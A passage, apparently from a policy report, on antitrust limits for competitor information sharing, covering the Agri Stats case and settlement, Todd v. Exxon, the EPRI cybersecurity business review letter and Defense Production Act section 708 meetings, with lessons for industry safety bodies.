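Disclosing interests is the obvious first step, but a list of employers would not have been enough at ASME. James's job at M&M was presumably no secret, but the committee did not know that he and Hardin had written the inquiry. In *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior*, Hoke (2011), who was general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers, thought that knowing this would probably have changed the decision to let Hardin answer it. Members therefore need to declare their involvement in the particular matter and then withdraw from it entirely, since James's partial withdrawal in 1972 did little good.

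After the case, ASME began requiring all staff and committee volunteers to sign a pledge to follow its conflict-of-interest guidelines. In the policy, *Conflicts of Interest*, ASME accepts that knowledgeable people may have potential conflicts and sets procedures for handling them instead of excluding everyone with a stake.

Balanced committees address White's concern, because manufacturers can contribute what they know without controlling the result. The American Petroleum Institute, for example, caps each interest category at one-third of the votes. But a cap has to suit the body that votes. A one-third limit might not have stopped the 230 steel recruits in 1980, who made up only 29 percent of the total even if all of them voted. A waiting period before new members could vote would have worked better. Interpretations need balance too, because a balanced subcommittee doesn't help if its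 chairman can answer inquiries alone. Hoke reported that ASME and other standards bodies now seek consensus on interpretations as well as standards.

Open membership gives a newcomer like Hydrolevel a chance to object before a committee condemns its product, and smaller AI developers could want the same protection from standards written by larger ones. But open membership also let the steel companies pack the meeting. A sensible compromise is to let anyone attend and apply, but restrict who votes. *Participating Codes Standards* described ASME committees with no fees or geographical limits. ASME chose their individual members for technical experience, ability to take part and the type of interest they represented. Many of the steel recruits would probably not have met those criteria.

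The Department of Justice (1970) had already sued ASME for allegedly restraining imports of foreign-made boilers. The case was settled without a finding of liability. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Final Judgment* (1972) required ASME to publish a procedure through which foreign manufacturers could qualify for its certification stamps on the same basis as domestic ones, and to give written reasons for every refusal. The judgment did not cover interpretations of the code, so it did not help Hydrolevel.

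ASME's biggest change was to how it handled interpretations. According to Texas A&M University, at least five people had to review each one before release, up from two. ASME also began publishing its interpretations, which had been private between the committee and the person who asked. Publication lets an affected company see a damaging answer without hearing about it from a former customer, and it lets other engineers check the reasoning. By 1980 ASME had found that a few published interpretations needed technical corrections and had published those too, which is modest but direct evidence that a second look catches mistakes. Having five people review the answers to 20,000 inquiries would take a lot of time, but form letters could answer many of them.

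ASME's letterhead for interpretations now also stated that an answer could change and that readers could appeal. An appeal does little good if the people hearing it have a stake in the outcome, or if they can consider only whether anyone broke a rule. Hydrolevel's complaint went to a subcommittee chaired by an executive of its main competitor, and Indian Head's complaint failed because the steel companies had technically complied with the rules.

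Appeals also have to be quick. Hydrolevel waited eleven weeks for a reply to its complaint, but M&M had already been using the first letter for most of a year. Indian Head asked for an interim amendment to the electrical code, and the association refused because it didn't consider the matter urgent enough. The association approved plastic conduit for buildings of fewer than three stories in the 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987.

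## Agri Stats: when pooled data still expose each company

Competitors can learn about each other's business by sending their figures to an outside firm, which combines them and sends everyone the results. Lawyers generally consider this safer than exchanging figures directly. Agri Stats, a company in Fort Wayne, Indiana, provided this service to nearly every large chicken, pork and turkey processor in the United States. In 2023 the Justice Department sued the company, alleging that its reports had helped the processors raise prices and hold back production for years.

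### The usual data rules

A meeting protocol that lets members pool data usually has some version of these rules:

- An independent collector receives the figures, so no member sees another's raw data.
- The results cover past periods, not current or future ones.
- The collector combines several companies' figures into totals or averages.
- The collector removes the names of companies, plants and customers.
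- Only certain employees see the results, and they usually don't include the people who set prices or plan products.
- Customers and other outsiders can get the same results as members.

When data are released after a delay, a company that cuts its price has time to win customers before competitors match it. Averages without company names make it hard to tell who cut the price. Limits on access matter because a sales manager who learns a competitor's output can act on it, while a safety engineer usually can't. When buyers have equal access to the data, they can notice that they are paying more than others.

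### The 1996 safety zone and its withdrawal

For almost three decades, many companies took the numbers for these rules from guidance written for hospitals and doctors. In their *Statements of Antitrust Enforcement Policy in Health Care* (1996), the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission described a safety zone for written surveys of prices or pay. Except in extraordinary circumstances, they would not challenge health care providers for taking part in a survey that met all of these conditions:

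1. A third party manages the survey, such as a government agency, a consultant, a university or a trade association.
2. The participants' data are more than three months old.
3. At least five providers contribute data to each published statistic.
4. No provider's data make up more than 25 percent of a statistic, by weight.
5. The survey combines the data enough that recipients cannot identify any particular provider's prices or pay.

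The agencies' safety zone did not bind private plaintiffs, who could still sue over a survey that met its conditions. A survey that did not meet them could still be lawful under the rule of reason. Lawyers in other industries adopted the zone's numerical thresholds anyway because no others were available.

The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, calling them "overly permissive" on information sharing, and the commission followed in July. Doha Mekki, a senior antitrust official at the department, had explained the reasoning in a speech. She said that exchanging information through an intermediary can harm competition as much as a direct exchange, and sometimes more. She also said that modern software can draw useful predictions from data more than three months old, especially when competitors use similar pricing algorithms.

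The agencies did not replace the zone with new numbers. In December 2024 they also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The best recent account of the department's thinking is its statement explaining the Agri Stats settlement, published in the Federal Register notice *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026). The department judges each exchange case by case. It is more concerned if the information reveals prices, output or costs, is detailed and recent, and comes from a source that competitors trust. It also considers whether buyers can see the same information. Prices several months old may still be current if contracts last a year.

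Judging each survey case by case is more accurate than applying a fixed three-month rule, but it requires a lawyer and perhaps an economist. An association's staff could check a survey against the five conditions in an afternoon. The conditions on the number and size of contributors also have a mathematical basis that hasn't changed since 1996.

### How an average gives a company away

Suppose three chicken companies, A, B and C, report their drumstick prices to a consultant, who tells them that the average is $1.10 a pound. A, which charged $1.00, can work out that the three prices add up to $3.30, so B's and C's prices add up to $2.30 and average $1.15. A now knows that it could probably raise its price by several cents without losing many customers.

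If a supermarket buyer then mentions that B charged $1.08, A can subtract that from $2.30 to find that C charged $1.22. A now knows each competitor's exact price, even though the consultant never named anyone.

A company can multiply a simple average by the number of contributors and subtract its own figure to get its competitors' combined total. Each competitor's figure it learns leaves one fewer unknown, so with five contributors it would have to know three competitors' prices to calculate the fourth.

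A group of four companies could not qualify for the safety zone, because each statistic needed five contributors. They would also have found it nearly impossible to meet the 25 percent limit, since four shares can all stay within it only if each is exactly 25 percent. This is a problem in any field with few leading companies, such as frontier AI.

Pooling data from five contributors may not hide each one's figures if the collector publishes overlapping reports. Suppose one report shows that five plants processed an average of 1 million birds, and another shows that four of the same plants averaged 900,000. The five plants processed 5 million birds in total and the four processed 3.6 million, so the remaining plant processed 1.4 million.

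### What Agri Stats collected

Agri Stats took data directly from the processors' accounting systems. According to the government's complaint, a specialist spent two to three weeks at a new subscriber's site matching its records to Agri Stats' categories. For chicken, the data included:

- the number of breeding chicks placed on farms, feed costs and mortality;
- wages, overtime and the speed of processing lines;
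- every sale, with the customer, the product and the price.

Agri Stats audited the figures, converted them to common measures and sent them back in reports hundreds of pages long. Weekly sales reports usually came out on Thursdays and covered the previous week. Some averages included only two processors, so one could calculate the other's price by subtraction.

Agri Stats' subscribers accounted for more than 95 percent of American chicken, over 80 percent of turkey and at least 84 percent of pork slaughter capacity in the years the government's economist studied, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Agri Stats' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). Processors had to contribute complete data to receive the reports, and Agri Stats would not sell them to supermarkets or restaurants. An Agri Stats employee told one restaurant group to imagine negotiating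 with Tyson while holding Tyson's profit figures, and added, "That would not be a good situation for us."

One weekly Agri Stats report showed a processor that its marinated drumsticks ranked seventh in price among eight sellers, and how much revenue it was losing by charging less than the average. The processor had little reason to fear raising its price, since six competitors already charged more. Agri Stats' consultants pointed out such "opportunities" in meetings with individual processors, advice that a Smithfield executive summarized as "Just raise your price." Sometimes the same employee advised several competitors.

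Tyson began using the weekly reports this way in January 2010, when its fresh supermarket chicken sold for 3.8 cents a pound less than the national average. By May 2012 it had raised its average price by more than 20 percent. Its competitors were raising their prices too, so the average Tyson was trying to reach kept rising.

The reports on breeding chicks show why the age of data can be misleading. A hen starts laying about six months after a company places her on a farm, so the number of chicks placed last month helps predict how much chicken will reach the market well into the future. In 2009 the chief executive of Sanderson Farms told investors that Agri Stats' data showed "nobody's going to ramp up", and that it therefore made no sense for Sanderson to ramp up either.

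Agri Stats was a third party, so it met the most familiar condition of the safety zone. An independent collector protects competition mainly by withholding information, but Agri Stats gave processors more information they could use, because they had more reason to trust its audited figures than what a competitor might tell them over the phone.

### How processors put the names back

Many reports gave a separate row of figures for each plant, with a number in place of its name. The complaint alleges that readers could identify the plants in a few steps:

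1. They checked the list of participating companies and plants, which Agri Stats usually included.
2. They looked for a row with an unusual feature, such as a product that only one plant made.
3. They searched the other reports for the same figure. Agri Stats often gave figures to four decimal places, so a match was unlikely to be a coincidence.
4. They combined the rows to see that plant's costs, output and profits.

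Tyson's director of competitive intelligence testified that he traced plants from one report to another in this way. Tyson also held regular meetings, known as the "naming process", to identify competitors' pork plants. At Mountaire, another chicken company, an employee considered identifying plants part of her official duties. A Butterball employee boasted, "I can pick the companies for rankings with 100% certainty."

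Subscribers told Agri Stats that this was happening, but according to the complaint it did nothing to stop it. Agri Stats had no antitrust compliance program. At least one subscriber said it would cancel some reports if Agri Stats removed the list of participants. In 2016 an Agri Stats account manager told Cargill how its ground turkey prices compared with other suppliers' at three named retailers. At Walmart, for example, one of Cargill's products cost about 20 cents more than the main competitor's.

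Removing names was therefore a weak safeguard for Agri Stats' plant-level data. Its readers worked in the industry, had a list of the possible sources and had a strong incentive to match the data to them. Members of a safety body are in much the same position when they read an anonymous report about a competitor's accident.

### The lawsuit and the company's defense

The Justice Department filed its suit on September 28, 2023, and six states later joined. They challenged the exchange itself under the rule of reason, so they had to show that it harmed competition.

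The government's economist, Marc Rysman, found that chicken processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price that looked low in Agri Stats reports as to cut one that looked high. Agri Stats paused its pork and turkey reports in late 2019 because of private lawsuits. After accounting for other factors, Rysman estimated that without the reports, pork prices fell by up to 14.7 percent and turkey prices by up to 13.6 percent. Bacon prices rose by more than 20 percent after Agri Stats started a bacon report, then fell by about 8.6 percent after the report stopped.

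These comparisons are more persuasive than emails about "price courage", which show that processors wanted to raise prices but not that the reports helped them succeed. But "up to" means that these are the largest estimates, and the pandemic disrupted meat markets within months of the 2019 pause. The government's case also never went to trial, where Agri Stats could have challenged the comparisons.

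Agri Stats denied breaking the law. Its lawyer said the Justice Department had investigated similar claims about chicken nearly a decade earlier and found no evidence of wrongdoing, Agriculture Dive reported. The company's president, Eric Scholer, said its reports had helped chicken producers expand production and reduce costs, according to Farm Policy News' *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing* (2026). Comparisons between plants can do this, because a manager who learns that other farms lose half as many birds has reason to find out why. The department accepted that shared information can make inefficient companies more efficient, but warned that companies may invest less in new methods if competitors can quickly copy them.

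Agri Stats also asked the court to rule for it without a trial. According to its opponents, the company argued in its motion that only its sales reports could have caused any harm, that the government needed direct evidence of higher prices across the whole market, and that the pork and turkey claims were no longer a live dispute because it had stopped those reports. Judge John Tunheim denied the motion in February 2026 because "numerous fact issues remain", MLex's *Agri Stats' motion for summary judgment in US DOJ information-sharing suit denied* (2026) reported.

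### The settlement

A trial before the judge was due to start on May 18, 2026, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case*. On May 7 the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement instead. Agri Stats admitted no wrongdoing. It has had to follow the settlement's terms since the judge signed an interim order on May 18, but he does not appear to have given final approval by early December.

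Agri Stats must stop its sales reports and the consulting based on them. It can continue most other reports, but only under new rules, some of which are looser than the old safety zone:

| | 1996 safety zone | Proposed Agri Stats judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest contributors to a statistic | Five | Three |
| Largest contributor's share | 25 percent | 70 percent |
| Age of data | More than three months | At least 45 days on average, and 90 days after a production decision |
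| Identification of contributors | Recipients must not be able to identify a provider's prices or pay | No lists of participants and no rankings; figures for a single plant or company only in limited cases |
| Access for outsiders | No requirement | Anyone in the United States can buy most reports |

The limits on the number and size of contributors apply only to reports that cover at least half of U.S. sales in the relevant segment. A court-appointed monitor will check compliance for up to seven years, and the judgment will last ten years.

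In the settlement, the department accepted weaker numbers than the 1996 ones it had withdrawn as too permissive, but it also imposed restrictions that the 1996 safety zone did not. Agri Stats can no longer sell price surveys to processors, and the settlement requires equal access and a monitor. The settlement is also a compromise with one company, so another association shouldn't treat its numbers as a new safety zone.

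A pooled average would not protect a dominant company's data very well. Suppose three processors account for 70, 20 and 10 percent of the volume in a report. The largest has costs of 60 cents a pound and the other two have costs of 50 cents, so the weighted average is 57 cents. The company with 20 percent can remove its own figure and calculate that the other two average 58.75 cents, which is close to the largest company's true cost. Agri Stats can no longer reveal how many companies contributed, which makes this calculation harder, but people in a concentrated industry can often guess the number.

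The 90-day rule also leaves a gap because hens take about six months to start laying, so a three-month-old figure for chicks placed still gives competitors advance notice of changes in production. Competitors will see only averages or totals for several companies, but in 2014 Agri Stats needed only an industry total to advise processors that no surplus of chicken was coming.

The settlement is stricter about new price information. Agri Stats' subsidiary, Express Markets, can continue its less detailed chicken price reports, which anyone can buy. To add a product category on its own initiative, it must show that at least five processors make the product, that none has more than half the sales, and that three meat buyers have asked for the figures.

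Antitrust lawyer Basel Musharbash, quoted in Common Dreams, said the settlement "legalizes meat price-fixing" as long as large retailers can see the data too. That is an overstatement, because an agreement on prices remains per se illegal. But his point about equal access is sound, since public information helps sellers as well as buyers. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing individual concrete makers' prices to encourage competition. The economists Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard later found that prices rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year.

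Agri Stats also settled private lawsuits over turkey, chicken and pork without paying money, according to DTN's *DOJ Settles Agri Stats Antitrust Case* (2026). In July 2026, Judge Harjani of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ruled for five turkey producers on the claim that exchanging information through Agri Stats was itself unlawful (*In re Turkey Antitrust Litigation*, 2026). But he sent three of them, Butterball, Jennie-O and Prestage, to trial on the claim that they had agreed to restrict production. The buyers' evidence for that agreement included the Agri Stats reports, emails between competitors, and the producers' conduct in their trade association, the National Turkey Federation. In November, another set of buyers won final approval of about $90 million in settlements, according to PYMNTS's *Turkey Buyers Secure Final Approval of $90M Price-Fixing Settlements*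 (2026).

### Pay surveys and the meetings around them: Todd v. Exxon

Agri Stats mostly advised its subscribers separately. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), by contrast, competitors allegedly met to discuss their pooled data, and the federal appeals court in New York thought this made the exchange more suspicious.

Roberta Todd sued 14 oil and petrochemical companies on behalf of their managerial, professional and technical employees. The companies accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the industry's revenue. She alleged that they had regularly surveyed one another's salaries and salary budgets, matched jobs so that the figures were comparable, and used a consultant to compile the results. Some results covered as few as three companies. Employees could not see the results, so they could not use them to ask for a raise.

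The trial court dismissed the complaint, but the appeals court revived it in an opinion by Sonia Sotomayor, now a Supreme Court justice. She wrote that exchanging information could violate section 1 even without an agreement to fix salaries. Current figures and plans for future pay were more troubling than old figures, and the consultant's averages offered less protection because they covered so few companies. The meetings added to the concern because they gave the companies a chance to discuss how each would use the results.

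The ruling in *Todd* decided only that the case could continue, and in 2008 a federal court in New Jersey ruled for the oil companies without a trial. The case therefore shows which features of a survey can lead to years of litigation, but it doesn't show that the surveys lowered anyone's pay.

Discussion at a meeting can also reveal which companies are behind carefully anonymized data. Suppose an anonymous chart shows that one refinery had three times as many equipment failures as the others. If an engineer at the meeting explains that her refinery was using a new alloy, everyone knows which bar is hers and can look for her company in the next chart. An association that pools commercial data should probably circulate the results in writing instead of discussing them at a meeting. A safety body can't easily do that, because explanations like the engineer's are often the most valuable part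 of what members share.

### Which rules suit safety data

If a valve cracks at one plant, other plants with the same valve need to know within days. A three-month delay could lead to deaths. An average failure rate won't explain why the valve cracked, and a rule requiring five contributors would block a report about an accident that has happened only once. Engineers also need to know whom to ask about temperatures, materials and maintenance.

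Equal access can also be dangerous. If companies exchange details of an unfixed software flaw, publishing those details would help attackers. A safety body can give them to a regulator immediately and publish them once the companies have fixed the flaw, but this protects buyers less than publishing them at the time of the exchange. The Justice Department also considers an exchange riskier if competitors trust the data, but a safety report is useless if nobody trusts it.

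Using an independent collector carries over better to safety sharing. NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and other aviation workers since 1976. Before releasing a report, it removes identifying details but keeps the description of what went wrong. Removing those details protects identities partly because there are so many pilots and flights. If only four companies use a technology, the description may be enough to identify the company.

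The agencies wrote the antitrust safety zone for surveys of prices and pay, so failing its numerical tests does not make a safety report unlawful. Whether the report contains competitively sensitive information matters more.

The settlement still lets Agri Stats limit sales of some figures, including averages for mortality, medication and the condemnation of unfit birds, to companies that contribute data. The department said the evidence had not indicated that this information could harm competition. But most of the figures about live animals can be sold this way only after the animals have left production.

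Agri Stats can also keep reporting individual operations' feed recipes, without names, if the company concerned agrees. Those reports must leave out mortality, weight and age, presumably because a reader could combine these figures to estimate a competitor's output. A mortality rate that is acceptable as an industry average can therefore be too revealing when it appears beside one operation's feed recipe.

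A safety body could handle incidents and statistics separately. Incident reports could go quickly to a short list of safety staff, with full technical detail but without costs, customers, production volumes or restart dates. Routine statistics could go through an independent collector under conditions similar to those from 1996. Whoever edits the incident reports needs to know the industry well, because even the number of hours a furnace ran before it failed can reveal how much the plant produced.

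## Meetings under government review: the EPRI exchange and the Defense Production Act

Before a U.S. safety body adopts its own rules for sharing incident reports, it can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, a written statement of whether the department would currently challenge the rules. If the matter concerns national defense, the government can also bring competitors together under section 708 of the Defense Production Act. Officials then attend the meetings, and participants gain a limited defense against antitrust claims.

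### Sharing security flaws in the power industry

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) is a nonprofit that does research for energy companies. By 2000 those companies depended heavily on computers and had linked their systems to those of suppliers, customers and competitors. A presidential commission had concluded in 1997 that sharing information was the quickest way to protect industries such as electricity and banking from computer attacks. EPRI asked the Justice Department about a program in which members would share:

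- security practices, such as how to search for weak points and how to restore service after an attack;
- flaws in particular products, including test results, proposed fixes and doubts about those fixes;
- possibly, at a later stage, reports of attacks as they happened.

EPRI would pass information about a flaw to the product's manufacturer and invite it to join the exchange. The discussions might also lead to common security specifications for future equipment, which EPRI would send to every affected manufacturer.

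Joel Klein, who headed the Antitrust Division, replied on October 2, 2000, that the Department of Justice (2000) was "not presently inclined" to challenge the program. He relied on several limits that EPRI had promised to observe:

1. Members would share only information directly related to physical security or cybersecurity.
2. They would not discuss specific prices for equipment or systems.
3. No company would reveal its own prices, capacity or future plans.
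4. Vendors would not use the program to negotiate with members or with one another.
5. Neither EPRI nor its members would recommend for or against a manufacturer's products, and each company would make its own purchasing decisions.

Any company directly involved in producing or delivering energy could join on equal terms. Klein added that the exchange might help competition if it made security cheaper and customers got some of the savings.

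Klein did not mention agendas, minutes or lawyers at meetings. He may have taken them for granted, but his reasoning depended on limits to what members could share and decide together. A body that copied only a protocol's meeting procedures would therefore miss the limits that reassured the department.

The letter also offers a way to discuss suppliers without organizing a boycott. EPRI's members could name a faulty product because the manufacturer had a chance to respond and nobody was allowed to propose that members jointly stop buying it.

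Each member would also decide for itself how much risk to accept, whereas the German car makers gave up a similar freedom when they agreed on AdBlue tanks. EPRI had an easier case because its members mostly bought the equipment they were discussing, and few households choose an electricity company for its network security. The department would have had more reason to worry if the equipment's manufacturers had met to compare unreleased security features, since they might have stopped trying to outdo one another.

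### What a business review letter does not promise

The title of the department's press release, *Justice Department Approves Information Exchange Proposed by the Electric Power Research Institute* (2000), made the letter sound more favorable than it was. Klein based his answer on EPRI's assurances and reserved the right to sue if the program proved anticompetitive in purpose or effect. The letter did not provide for officials to attend meetings or check that members followed the rules.

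A business review letter states only the department's intentions. The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue, so a company with a letter could still have to pay treble damages. The letter offers some reassurance about criminal charges because, according to its regulation on business reviews, the department has never brought a criminal case against conduct it had cleared if the applicant made full disclosure when asking.

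The department can also change its position. In February 2015 it wrote favorably about a patent licensing policy proposed by IEEE, an engineering society that sets technical standards. Five years later, under new leadership, the department issued a supplement objecting that people had misread the letter as an endorsement.

IEEE waited about four months for its original answer, but the department can move much faster in an emergency. On March 24, 2020, the department and the Federal Trade Commission promised to answer urgent requests about the pandemic within seven days of receiving the necessary information. By April 4, the department had cleared a plan by five medical distributors, including McKesson and Cardinal Health, to help the government get protective equipment to hospitals.

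Publicity is another drawback. The department releases the request and its letter immediately and the supporting documents within 30 days, though an applicant can ask it to withhold some material. Publishing a set of meeting rules is acceptable, but a company may hesitate to apply if it has to describe an unfixed security flaw to explain why the meetings are necessary.

### The 2014 cyber statement and the 2015 act

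EPRI's letter covered only EPRI's program, but in April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission gave similar reassurance to companies in general. Next TV's *DOJ* reports that the agencies said properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was "not likely" to raise antitrust concerns, and describes this as their first policy statement on the subject since the EPRI letter. The agencies reasoned that this information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. For example, a company can use a malware signature to block an attack, but not to learn what a competitor will charge next month.

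Private plaintiffs could still sue, so Congress created an antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Private companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose, or by helping one another prevent or investigate an attack. An indicator is information needed to identify a threat, such as a software vulnerability or a method of getting past a security control. The companies do not need prior approval or a government official present.

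The exemption is narrow and does not permit price fixing, market division, boycotts, or the exchange of prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition. The act can protect a company's report that attackers exploited a flaw in its billing software, but it probably does not protect an added statement that the company will delay a new product while it fixes the flaw.

The act is also temporary. Congress originally set it to expire in September 2025, and it has since lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The latest short extension keeps it in force until December 11, 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

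Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). A long-term renewal has stalled because Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, insists that it include a provision on speech, Roll Call reported in *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

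Sharing that took place while the act was in force stays protected after it lapses. Planning is still difficult, because a company that agrees today to share threat reports every week may lose the exemption next week. A cautious safety body would write rules that are lawful even without the act, much as EPRI did in 2000, and treat the exemption as extra protection.

### How a section 708 meeting works

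The EPRI letter and the 2015 act both concern sharing information, but competitors in an emergency may need to do more than that. Suppose three distributors are all about to ship masks to New York while hospitals in Detroit run out. If they agree that one will supply New York and the others Detroit, they have allocated customers, which is normally per se illegal. A business review letter could not make that agreement lawful, but section 708 of the Defense Production Act might give the distributors a defense.

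The current text is in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. Congress added most of the meeting rules in 1975. Before then, the statute exempted approved conduct from antitrust law under certain conditions. The process now works as follows:

1. **A sponsor begins the talks.** The President must find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or preparedness. A Senate-confirmed official can then act as sponsor, but must consult the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission at least ten days before approaching companies. The Attorney General must also approve the approach.
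2. **The sponsor gives notice.** At least seven days before a meeting to draft the agreement, the sponsor publishes its time, place and subject in the Federal Register.
3. **Officials attend.** The sponsor or a delegate chairs the drafting meeting, and representatives of the Attorney General and the commission take part. Other interested people may attend unless the sponsor finds legal grounds for closing the meeting. They may submit written views either way.
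4. **Someone makes a verbatim transcript.** The chair sends it to the antitrust agencies, and the public can read it, apart from classified information, trade secrets and other protected material.
5. **Two officials approve the agreement.** The sponsor certifies that it is necessary and sends it to Congress. The Attorney General must find in writing that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose, and that the purpose requires an agreement at all.

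An approved agreement lasts five years unless both officials renew their findings. Either can change or end it sooner.

The rules are a little looser once companies start carrying out the agreement. A federal employee must still attend every meeting, but antitrust officials can choose whether to go. Participants must keep minutes and other records, and must agree in writing to let officials inspect them. For a closed meeting, the sponsor can publish the notice up to ten days afterward.

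This arrangement fixes several weaknesses of an ordinary meeting protocol. The official who chairs the meeting is not paid by the members and can stop a discussion without worrying about losing their dues. The transcript also preserves awkward exchanges that a secretary might leave out. But an official in the main session would still have missed the lysine producers' price talks in nearby hotel rooms.

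### The limits of the defense

Participants sometimes call their protection immunity, but it is a defense that a company has to raise after somebody sues or prosecutes it. It applies to federal antitrust law and similar state laws. To use it, the company must prove that:

- it acted to develop or carry out a voluntary agreement that the President or a delegate initiated;
- it followed the statute, the regulations and the agreement's terms;
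- the government authorized and actively supervised the agreement.

If the company was carrying out the agreement, it must also prove that its action was within the agreement's scope. The distributors in the mask example could defend their delivery schedule if an approved plan covered it, but they could not defend an agreement on mask prices merely because they reached it at the same meeting. The defense also fails if the other side shows that the company acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law.

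Active supervision probably matters most in practice. A federal employee who attends but does not know what the companies are deciding might give them little help in court. A good record also helps the companies, because they must prove they complied and could lose the defense if the record is incomplete. Section 708 does not protect them from foreign authorities such as the European Commission.

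### The pandemic agreement

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used section 708 during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate the supply of medical goods. On March 27, 2020, the President delegated the necessary authority to the secretary of health and the secretary of homeland security, whose department includes FEMA. FEMA's *Meeting To Develop Pandemic Response; Voluntary Agreement* (2020), published on May 12, announced a public online meeting for May 21, with a second on May 27 if necessary. FEMA published the final text, *Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020), on August 17.

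That was 14 weeks after the first notice and nearly five months after the President's order. The medical distributors had received their business review letter in early April. It did not give them the same protection, but they could start work while hospitals still urgently needed equipment.

FEMA chaired the committee that ran the agreement. MedTech Dive reported that AdvaMed, which represents medical device makers, had asked at the May meeting to become a party, and that FEMA planned to invite relevant organizations to join. FEMA's choice of whom to invite affects competition, because companies outside the agreement may learn less about where demand is greatest. Section 708 requires the participants to be reasonably representative of the industry, so an excluded company has some grounds to object.

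FEMA carried out the August agreement through separate plans of action, each covering one part of the pandemic response. The agreement itself did not settle who would supply what. The first plan covered protective equipment and had a subcommittee for each type. FEMA also promised quarterly public meetings. It published four more plans in May 2021, nine months after the agreement (FEMA, 2021).

FEMA published notices even for short meetings. In October 2021, it announced in the Federal Register two half-hour meetings held on September 30 and October 7 (FEMA, 2021). The public learned of both only afterward, which the statute permits for closed meetings, but a customer who reads such a notice can only ask for the records.

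It is hard to tell how much the agreement achieved. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that from March 2020 to September 2021 the government used the Defense Production Act for 73 prioritized contracts and orders, 60 projects and other actions to expand production, and one overarching voluntary agreement. GAO's example of what the prioritized contracts produced was the delivery of more than 800 million N95 respirators. Its example for the agreement was a plan that helped coordinate the distribution of protective equipment. Better coordination is harder to count than respirators, so this comparison may understate the agreement's value, but it does not suggest that section 708 was central to the response.

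Inexperience may have contributed to the difficulty. Some members of Congress doubted that FEMA was equipped to manage the act's powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). FEMA acknowledged that it may have had too few trained staff. These criticisms concerned the Defense Production Act as a whole, but using section 708 requires people who understand both the industry and the meeting rules, and an agency is unlikely to find them during an emergency.

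### Nuclear fuel, munitions and the statute's current status

The government used section 708 before the pandemic, for example to plan military sealift with shipping companies, and has turned to it again since. In a May 2025 executive order, the president told the Energy Department to seek agreements among nuclear fuel companies. The department issued its meeting rules that August (Code of Federal Regulations, *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act*, 2025) and scheduled the first meeting for October 14 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Establish New Consortium for Nuclear Fuel Supply Chain*).

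The public had only about a week, from November 17 to November 24, to comment on the draft agreement (Department of Energy, *DPA Consortium Voluntary Agreement Open for Public Comment*, 2025). The Antitrust Division's finding appeared in the Federal Register (2025) on December 19, about nine weeks after the scheduled first meeting and nearly seven months after the executive order.

The companies soon needed a revised agreement, and a second finding appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on April 23. It covers work from uranium mining to the reprocessing of used fuel. When the Department of Justice approved the revision, it called the antitrust defense "limited" and promised to keep monitoring the consortium with the Energy Department and the Federal Trade Commission.

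Munitions makers may be the next to use section 708 of the Defense Production Act. The weapons industry lacks capacity for parts such as solid rocket motors and guidance systems, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. In a memorandum of June 11, 2026, the President delegated section 708 authority to the Secretary of War (Federal Register, 2026). The Secretary must still consult the antitrust agencies and get the Attorney General's approval before approaching companies.

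Section 708 has no expiry date. Most of the Defense Production Act must be renewed periodically (the latest deadline was September 30, 2026), but the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists section 708 among the exceptions. Most of the act's other powers had lapsed when the nuclear fuel consortium was due to hold its first meeting in October 2025.

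Compared with a cyber exchange that relies on the 2015 act, a section 708 agreement therefore has a more stable legal basis. It also takes much longer to set up:

| | Ordinary association meeting | Exchange with a business review letter | Section 708 meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who watches | Association staff, sometimes with a lawyer | The same people; the Justice Department reviews only the plan | A federal employee, with antitrust officials also present when companies draft the agreement |
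| Record | The association's minutes | The association's minutes, plus a public request and letter | A verbatim transcript of drafting meetings; later records open to official inspection |
| Time for approval | None needed | Less than two weeks for medical distributors in 2020; about four months for IEEE | Fourteen weeks from the first notice for FEMA |
| Protection | None beyond ordinary antitrust law | The department's current intention not to sue | A defense to federal and state antitrust claims, which the company must prove |

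Section 708 would usually be too slow and elaborate for routine exchanges of safety information. Engineers who need to warn competitors about a cracked valve cannot wait 14 weeks, and they seldom need a defense if they share only the technical facts. The procedure makes more sense when companies want to do something that antitrust law would otherwise forbid, such as dividing up deliveries in a shortage.

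### The missing general guidance

Most associations have neither a business review letter nor a federal sponsor, so they depend on published guidance. From April 2000 the main source was the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission wrote together. The agencies explained how they weighed the benefits and harms of joint work and offered two safety zones. They generally would not challenge a collaboration whose members together had no more than 20 percent of the market, or joint research if at least three other independent groups had the means to do comparable work.

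The safety zones did not cover per se illegal agreements such as price fixing, and a group of dominant companies would exceed the 20 percent limit. Those companies could still use the guidelines to see how officials would analyze their plans. The agencies had also relied on the guidelines in their 2014 statement on cyber threats.

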